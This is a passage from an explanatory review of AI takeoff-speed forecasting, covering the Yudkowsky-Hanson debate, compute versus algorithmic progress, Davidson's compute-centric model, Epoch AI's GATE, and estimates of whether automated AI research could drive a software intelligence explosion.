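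The dispute over whether AI would advance through a few big insights or many small ones is the hardest to score, because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson said what counts as an insight. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more deep insights would be enough to build a mind, and he once suggested that one or two might let a machine pull ahead. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the sum of many small improvements over GPT-3, which sounds like what Hanson predicted. But the transformer's central idea is simple, and much of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from making the same design larger.

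Yudkowsky also argued in 2011 that Hanson's case depended on there being "no master trick to learning or producing content". Training a large neural network on nearly everything people have written looks much like such a trick. But it did not give its discoverers the kind of lead Yudkowsky feared, partly because rivals could copy it and partly because using it required buying the chips.

### Two parcels sent to 2008

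Some readers of the 2023 scoring used a thought experiment to try to separate the effect of ideas from that of hardware. They asked whether language models would have come sooner if researchers in 2008 had been sent a large supply of modern AI chips, or if they had been sent the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and a few other papers on how to train one.

The reader who chose the papers thinks people in 2008 could have connected the graphics chips they had, or ordered special ones from a factory, and trained a small but useful GPT within a year. The reader also thinks that, given only modern chips, they would have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because designing experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results take longer than waiting for the computer.

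The numbers partly support this. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it could have trained neural networks at a third of that speed, it would have trained the original transformer in about six hours. GPT-3, the scaled-up version that made the transformer famous, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which would have taken Roadrunner about thirty years.

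The argument for chips starts with the experiments they make possible. A modern chip rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could train AlexNet in under half an hour, again assuming it runs at a third of full speed. The original training took five or six days. Someone with a thousand such chips could try thousands of network designs in a week. If researchers find good designs mainly by trying many and keeping what works, access to these chips would lead them to the ideas.

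Anyone who chooses the papers therefore assumes that discovery is limited by human thought, while anyone who chooses the chips assumes that it is limited by the chance to test ideas. The comparison also favours the papers because the researchers who wrote them ran their experiments on the hardware of the 2010s, so the papers already contain the results of that compute.

### Compute or algorithms?

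*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. Because training compute grew even faster, the paper attributed 60% to 95% of the performance improvement to compute and the rest to algorithms.

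Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is higher and much less certain. It puts the yearly gain at about 6 times, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

If physical compute in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 3.6 / (ln 3.6 + ln a)

where a is the yearly gain from algorithms. For a = 3 the share is 54%, and for a = 6 it is 42%. Across Epoch AI's whole range it runs from 100% down to 25%. Someone who wants to show that compute mattered most and someone who wants to show that ideas did can both find a figure inside that range. Neither end supports Yudkowsky's expectation that compute would hardly matter.

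A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated a still higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year. This figure measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls after somebody has reached it. Later developers have an easier job because they know the level is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on text that the stronger model wrote. Producing that text also took compute, but it is counted in the leader's total and not in theirs. The leading laboratory therefore can't expect its own methods to improve at the catch-up rate.

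### Algorithms that need compute

All these calculations treat compute and algorithms as separate causes. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations one at a time from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations they surveyed accounted for less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

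Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that had been standard for language, at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a laboratory that had stayed at the scale of 2012 would have gained far less from switching. As an invented example, if an old design needs C^1.25 units of compute to match a new design that uses C units, the two are equal at C = 1. The new design is 10 times as efficient at C = 10,000 and 100 times as efficient at C = 100,000,000, with no change to either algorithm. By extrapolating from their experiments and adding estimates from other work, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

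Researchers may also need compute to find the ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in the training of two recent language models and estimates the hardware used to develop each. Developers could have produced about half of them with no more than eight H100s, a common AI chip of 2023, but needed more for the rest. This is good evidence that many useful ideas take little compute to find by today's standards. But eight H100s together perform nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, so they would have outpaced Roadrunner on such work.

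These results make it misleading to divide the gains into separate shares for compute and algorithms. If the transformer helps more at large scale, some of the gain credited to algorithms would disappear without the chips. Extra chips would also have done little for the neural networks of 2006, because researchers could hardly train deep ones. Since 2012, compute and algorithms have always improved together.

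The record cannot settle the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky has since argued that recent progress needed so much compute because of the researchers' limits, rather than any requirement of computer science. On this view, a cleverer designer could have used far less. The history of the 2010s and 2020s counts against anyone who expected human researchers to manage with so little. But no designer much cleverer than humans was at work in those decades, so the record can't show how much compute one would need.

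## How does a compute-centred model represent takeoff?

To quantify takeoff speed, a modeller must first choose what to time. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed measuring how quickly world output doubles. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) instead uses the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it, which Davidson could calculate from FLOP.

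### From doublings of output to shares of tasks

Earlier writers classified takeoffs by how long they last. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. But, as AI Impacts points out, people rarely specified what would count as a takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) measures takeoff by growth in world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. If growth jumped from today's 3% straight to 100%, takeoff would be fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, reasoning that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse one, which would already transform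 the economy.

The test divides each doubling time by the next. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, doublings that take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. By his figures, the ratios between 1100 and 1913 ranged from 2 to 2.7, and every ratio since then has been below 2. He expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

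World output can lag far behind AI capabilities. Building a house takes bricks as well as thinking, so ten times as many AI workers might add much less than ten times the output. Dangerous capabilities might also appear long before any economic sign of them. In the abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky expects, there would be no warning in economic statistics. Davidson therefore reported economic measures but focused on capabilities.

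Davidson's main measure is the time between AI being able to "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate 100%. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive work includes the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decisions about how to fix a leak. AI can readily automate a task if firms could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task, even if no one has been replaced yet. Davidson chose 20% because a few one-off successes, such as driving, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

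The percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could perform was a convenient measure for a model because economists already had equations for automating a share of tasks. Davidson acknowledged that this percentage is much harder to observe than output, since nobody can look it up.

### How much compute full automation takes

Davidson started from Cotra's biological anchors but set the compute requirement ten times higher, because automating all cognitive work is more demanding than reaching the transformative AI she forecast. His median estimate was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, meaning that experts in 2020 could have trained a system that does every cognitive task, given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it. The largest training run he cited had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

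He then needed the distance from 20% to 100%, which he called the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, which puts AI able to do 20% of tasks at about 10³² FLOP, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest two or fewer. The gap could be narrow because dividing a job between people and machines is awkward, so AI that can usefully do a fifth of the work may be nearly good enough to do all of it. It could be wide because computers are already superhuman at tasks that reward memory and speed, and might automate 20% of the economy that way while remaining far from automating the rest. None of this is strong evidence, and the gap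 is one of the two inputs that matter most.

The chips that train such a system could then run an enormous number of copies of it. If the 10³⁶ FLOP run lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the chips must perform 10²⁹ FLOP per second. If one copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, as Davidson assumed, the same chips could run 10¹³ copies, or ten trillion. With so much spare capacity, a developer could train a weaker system and run it for longer on each task. Davidson thought this might cut the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

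### How quickly effective compute grows

Three quantities multiply to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means algorithmic efficiency. The growth rates of the three quantities add, so Davidson could forecast each rate separately and sum them. He assumed that investment would accelerate at a "wake-up" point, when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks and companies and governments recognised its value.

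Total spending on AI chips would then double about every three years. The share of the world's chips used for the largest single run would also rise quickly until it reached a limit. When Davidson was writing, that share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one or two to remain by 2030.

For chips and software he used a law that economists fit to research in many industries:

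dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, either software efficiency or FLOP per dollar, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement. If it is 0.7, the default in the simulation, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are doing or have to wait for their results. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β is 0, the same researchers keep improving the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.8, each time A doubles, the growth rate the same researchers produce falls to 57% of what it was.

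Integrating the equation, and leaving out the starting level, gives

A = (β · δ · ∫R^λ dt)^(1/β)

Each doubling of accumulated research, after the discount for duplication, produces 1/β doublings of the technology. From past data, Davidson estimated that a doubling of accumulated research spending gave about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for chips (β = 0.2) and about 1.25 doublings of software (β = 0.8).

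If research effort grows at a steady rate g, the technology's growth rate settles at λ·g/β. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Research produces growth, but growth stays steady only while research effort keeps growing.

In a rough version of the calculation, Davidson left out λ. When accumulated software spending grows 25% a year, software improves by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Accumulated spending on chip research was growing only about 5% a year, so FLOP per dollar would at first double about every three years. Its growth would speed up gradually as the larger budgets added to the total.

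Together with spending, these rates raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

Growth between 2020 and 2025 was already faster than that, at slightly more than tenfold a year. Davidson had called his software figure conservative because most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years.

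### When AI does some of the research

The eight-year figure applies if nobody uses the new AI systems to do research. In Davidson's full simulation, people use AI in software, chip design and the rest of the economy as soon as it can do the tasks, so crossing part of the gap speeds up crossing the rest.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in some line of work. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as many workers. If AI increases output on its own tasks by the same factor, total output rises by that factor too, so automating half the tasks doubles output.

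AI can then do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, which helps until the human tasks hold everything up. Economists describe how badly they do so with a parameter ρ, which is negative when plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. With an unlimited supply of AI, output rises by at most

1 / (1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson set ρ at −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, so the exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. These ranges also apply to research, where output means the work done in a year. The last few tasks to be automated have a very large effect on output because people remain the bottleneck until those tasks are automated.

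Davidson also assumed that some tasks can be done only by equipment, not by people or AI. He guessed that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the compute used for experiments plays the role of equipment.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how faster research affects the timing. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, and physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, and crossing the gap takes 4 / 0.95, or about 4.2 years. If help from AI raises efficiency growth to ninefold a year, effective compute grows 27-fold, or 1.43 orders of magnitude, and the crossing takes about 2.8 years. Efficiency doubles twice as often, but the time falls by only a third because physical compute grows no faster than before.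 If the help arrives halfway across the gap, the crossing takes about 3.5 years.

### The results

Davidson built up his estimate in stages. A rough calculation that left out AI automation gave eight years. Including complications such as duplicated research raised this to about 12, and adding automation cut it to about five. To allow for uncertainty, he then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, which gave a median of about three years. The median gap in those runs was narrower, at 3.3 orders of magnitude, because he rejected draws implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. In some runs, research was also much easier to automate than other work.

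The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100%, provided that full automation arrives before 2100.

| Percentile | Simulations with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP | Simulations with about 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

His own estimate is more spread out than the simulation results. He added weight to very short takeoffs in case AI progress jumps, and to long ones because the simulation omits delays in collecting data, putting AI to work and moving people to new tasks. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he stressed that takeoff could last less than a year without any jump, because steady progress may be fast.

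The simulations give a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives for the same requirements. Davidson expected AI to become far better than people at nearly everything less than a year later, because AI would by then be doing the research.

### Where insight went

In Davidson's model, a better idea raises A, which has the same effect as adding chips. The model assumes that A rises smoothly with accumulated research, whereas Yudkowsky expected insights to come in jumps. A thousand small improvements are equivalent to one deep idea that saves as much compute in total. This equation fits Hanson's view of innovation much better than Yudkowsky's.

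Davidson kept the feedback part of Yudkowsky's argument. He described his model as a version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with numerical predictions, and he credited Carl Shulman with introducing many of its core ideas. Like Shulman's 2008 equation, Davidson's model lets research speed up further research, but it also tracks people, money and new chips year by year.

Someone who expects a new kind of AI to replace deep learning will reject most of a compute-centred model. Alexander's review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* presents this as the objection of Yudkowsky's side and illustrates it with the step from chimpanzees to humans. It adds that a new approach could appear at any point on the compute curve and might need less compute than the old one. Davidson replied that such a jump was possible, but that evolution was a single example of a process quite unlike AI research. He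 gave a probability of about 6% to a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He accounted for sudden insight only when he adjusted his forecast by judgement after running the simulations.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Epoch AI coded the simulation and put it online, where anyone can change the inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The compute needed for full automation matters most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap and then λ. Next come the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and how much the remaining human tasks limit research.

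The compute required for full automation affects takeoff in two ways. If the requirement is low, the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them can't be wide, because AI was still far from automating 20% in 2023. Developers could also cross much of a narrow gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, before that share reaches its limit.

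When Alexander tried the online version, most changes moved the dates without removing the sharp acceleration. Setting λ near zero removed it, as did making the remaining human tasks an extreme bottleneck. He thought both settings fitted poorly with what economists observe, though he acknowledged that a hundred million AI workers without bodies would be an unprecedented workforce. He also worried that forecasters with dozens of adjustable inputs tend to adjust them until the result matches what people around them already believe. He suspected this had affected the date more than the three-year takeoff, because there was no common opinion on takeoff length to match.

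The model can mislead someone who changes one input at a time, because the code uses the gap to space every automation milestone, including those below 20%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute and raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while keeping the requirement for 20% at 10³². The compute needed to automate 5% of tasks then falls to about a twelfth of what it was, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the change gives no reason to think the easiest tasks need less compute.

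Davidson claims that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This follows in the model because a wider gap lets weaker systems start helping with research sooner. In practice, whatever slows takeoff may also delay full automation. For example, if firms struggle to fit AI into their work, AI may also contribute less to research. The same model gives a slower takeoff and a later date for full automation when the gap is wider, bottlenecks between research tasks are tighter, and longer thinking cannot make up for a smaller training run.

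### Kannegieter's case for longer estimates

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop but gave five reasons to think it would run more slowly.

The equation for effective compute has no term for data. Kannegieter warned that AI-written text could pollute the internet and that lawsuits, unions and publishers might restrict what developers can use, setting progress back by years. Davidson agreed that these problems would tend to slow progress, though he thought AI-written data might be better than random internet text.

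Kannegieter also argued that no amount of compute would let the methods of 2020 do safety-critical work, because the models learned correlations and could not reason abstractly about new situations. Davidson thought abstract reasoning might come with scale, since understanding causes helps a model predict text it has not seen. But he accepted that new methods, such as better ways to handle memory, might be necessary and could significantly delay full automation. Models have since become far better at reasoning, through new training methods as well as more compute, so the improvement does not clearly show that either was right.

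Kannegieter argued that a firm may replace a worker with an AI that does the job worse but much more cheaply, and that displaced workers often end up in less productive jobs. Automating half of all tasks might then raise output by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, leaving less money for chips and research. Davidson conceded that his assumptions about growth were "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that this mattered much, because the share of output that people invest in AI affects the result far more than total output does. But if slow growth delayed wake-up, the difference would be large.

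Kannegieter's objection to λ = 0.7 concerns the equation itself. A study of machine learning research by Tamay Besiroglu found values of λ between 0.02 and 0.13, and estimated that doubling the impact of the first ten researchers would take about 2,060 more. Kannegieter calculated that a much lower λ delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, got a delay of two to three years with other settings.

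A calculation by Davidson, which Alexander quotes, shows how much depends on λ. Suppose 20,000 researchers now double software efficiency in two years, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work by the time of full automation. The same team would then need 200 years. With 100 million AI researchers, 5,000 times as many, simple division gives about two weeks, though Davidson cautiously said a month. With λ = 0.7, the work goes only about 390 times as fast (5,000^0.7), and the doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.1, the work goes 2.3 times as fast, and the doubling takes about 85 years.

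Davidson gave three replies. First, higher salaries make duplication look worse than it is in spending data, but he had already excluded them by basing his forecasts of research effort on how quickly the number of skilled people could grow. Second, a growing field has to hire weaker researchers, while every copy of an AI is as good as the first. Third, if duplication is severe, a laboratory can run fewer copies at higher speed. In the example, 20,000 copies that each think 5,000 times as fast would finish in two weeks whatever the value of λ. This third reply is strong only if chips can run one copy that fast and experiments don't delay it. Kokotajlo added that an AI assistant that doubles each researcher's speed does not add people who could duplicate one another's work, so λ should not apply to it.

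Kannegieter also argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, would freeze hardware progress for about 20 months. Davidson's reply did not address this. The model does not include such shocks, though a reader can roughly imitate one by slowing hardware growth.

### Letting investors decide

Davidson admitted that his treatment of investment was makeshift. Spending grows faster after wake-up than before, and he based both rates on past booms in semiconductors, munitions and research. In 2023, Alexander thought Davidson's guess of about 2034 for wake-up already looked far too late, and he doubted that the change would happen at a single moment.

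In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, and it combines a compute-based model of AI development, a model of which tasks AI automates, and a semi-endogenous growth model. GATE is called endogenous because it calculates the amount of investment, which Davidson had supplied as an input. If the expected returns from AI are large, investors put more into chips and research, which brings automation forward and changes the returns on further investment.

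GATE also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. A country that tries to triple its chip factories in a year pays more for each one than a country that takes a decade, because engineers and specialised machines are scarce. In Davidson's model, a user who doubts that spending can grow at a given rate has to enter a lower one. In GATE, investors weigh the added expense of faster expansion against what they expect to earn. Users can also test how policies change the outcome. GATE models investment differently from Davidson, but it still represents AI development through compute and algorithms, so it treats insight the same way.

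## Can better software alone drive takeoff when compute is fixed?

In Davidson's 2023 simulation, spending, chips and software all improve together, so new chip factories may contribute as much to a fast takeoff as new ideas do. Researchers have since studied a narrower case, in which AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research and their developer adds no more chips after that. If progress still speeds up, better ideas are driving takeoff, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, although the equation describing those ideas is now written in terms of FLOP.

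Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that software alone could well drive takeoff, because better training methods, network designs and data could make AI far more capable on existing chips. Sceptics often expect an intelligence explosion to wait for better chips, which take years to design and manufacture. The dispute matters to governments because most proposals for regulating AI do so through hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of compute. Fast software progress would soon make such a threshold out of date.

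### When growth accelerates

The derivation starts from the research-output law in Davidson's model:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort, λ discounts for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, R is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they run on it, so R = C·A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

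growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only A changes. Better software adds AI researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it by β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

If r equals 1, software grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Shulman's 2008 equation has the same form. If S is accumulated research after the discount for duplication, the law implies that dS/dt is proportional to C^λ · S^r, so r replaces the exponent p in the earlier worked version of his equation. The amount of compute again affects only the pace of progress, not whether it fizzles out or explodes. With λ at 0.7, ten times as many chips make everything happen about five times as fast.

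The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when accumulated research effort doubles. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months, so r would have to fall at some point as software approached physical limits.

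Even a fizzle could bring a thirtyfold gain in a year with no new chips, at a time when AI can already do all AI research. By Forethought's rough estimate, that is about how quickly leading AI systems improve now from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Judging how dangerous the first year would be therefore requires knowing how long the first doubling takes, as well as r.

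Forethought guesses that the first doubling would take a month or two, compared with about six months in 2025, because the new workforce would be so large. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do the work may need to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts, and the first doubling would take longer.

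### Estimating r from human research

The value of r can be estimated before research is automated, because the law counts a unit of research effort the same whoever supplies it. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought cites a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, across many families of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4, although Forethought warns against putting much weight on this estimate.

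Other researchers have made more careful estimates for particular fields. The table includes figures that Tadepalli collected from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper on the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
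| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes 1, and only narrowly. The vision estimates measure the compute needed to train a network to a given score, but the loop in the equation depends on the compute needed to run a trained AI. That determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips.

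Forethought raises its estimate of r to account for gains that these studies miss. Better prompting, fine-tuning and surrounding software multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures do not capture might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4. Neither adjustment is based on a measurement, and together they could change the estimate more than the field studies do.

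How far software alone could drive takeoff also depends on how long r stays above 1. Software running on fixed chips must have some limit, but Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level, since humans were only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Developers will also probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. If automated research arrives soon, r will have had less time to fall.

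### Experiments need compute too

The equation above leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test ideas by training and running networks. Every estimate in the table comes from a period when researchers had more compute each year. If they found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments, software progress might slow sharply once the supply of chips stopped growing.

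How much it would slow depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by planning each experiment more carefully. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. With experiment compute K, research labour L and equal weights on the two, research output is

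F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes √(KL). The table shows output for K = 1, relative to output with one unit of labour.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour only about doubles research speed at σ = 0.5 but multiplies it by 266 at σ = 2. At σ = 0.9, research cannot accelerate forever, but it could still become hundreds of times faster before compute stopped it, so the limit may not matter for some time.

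*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, so growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

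At σ = 1 the loop works only through labour's share of research, so r multiplied by that share must exceed 1. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill used a compute weight of that size with growth figures for a leading laboratory, where compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, the number of researchers 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. Dividing software growth by the weighted growth of the two inputs gives an r of about 0.96, and multiplying that by labour's one-third share gives about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1. A compute weight of one-tenth and an r of 1.89 would instead give 1.7, which is above it.

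### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from AI companies' spending. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should respond by using a lot more compute per researcher. When salaries rise 10% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rises by about 21% if σ is 2 and by about 5% if σ is 0.5.

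Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. From these data they estimated σ at 2.58, which would let AI researchers largely make up for fixed compute.

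Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As models grow, researchers may have to test their ideas on larger networks, so an experiment that would have been informative in 2018 may reveal little about a 2024 model. With this change, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

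The two estimates differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes half as expensive but the largest model takes eight times as many FLOP to train, a full-size experiment costs four times as much. If salaries only double over the same period, researchers become more expensive relative to FLOP but cheaper relative to experiments. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, they spent more on something that had become relatively cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. But if it is measured in experiments, its relative price rose, and the increased spending suggests that companies could not use researchers instead.

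Neither estimate is strong. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their data, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run therefore never changes, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it, but if its model were correct, adding training compute would have left σ unchanged, and instead σ fell sharply. The first estimate also dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which compute is a bottleneck.

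The disagreement is about whether better software reduces the compute that useful experiments need. If algorithms improve until a laptop can train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can run experiments on models that good. In the formula above, doubling both K and L doubles F whatever the value of σ, so if efficiency gains raised the number of useful experiments as fast as the number of AI researchers, the bottleneck would disappear and only r would matter. But if researchers always have to experiment on the largest models they can train, every efficiency gain goes into larger models, and the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

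Forethought gives some reasons to expect small experiments to be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They might concentrate on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute. But Forethought also notes that, in the past, each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms at a new scale, where they found easy gains, and that this would not happen with fixed hardware. It therefore lowered its estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which leaves the outcome open.

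Training time causes a related delay, since each generation of AI may take months to train however fast research goes. But a developer can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time while the effective compute behind the model still rises tenfold. Repeating this makes each run shorter than the last, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

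### Efficiency and capability

The equation for r rests on the assumptions that AI has already taken over all research and that a thousand weak researchers are worth as much as a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli drops both assumptions and divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Software progress then has two effects, which Tadepalli calls efficiency and capability. It reduces the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do (efficiency), and it increases the share of tasks AI can do (capability).

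Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone to cause an explosion. If AI needs less and less compute per task but never learns the remaining tasks, the people who do those tasks limit the pace of research. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks can make research at most about six times as fast. If AI learns more tasks but needs as much compute as before to run, the same chips are spread over more work and each task gets less AI labour. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines whether growth eventually accelerates.

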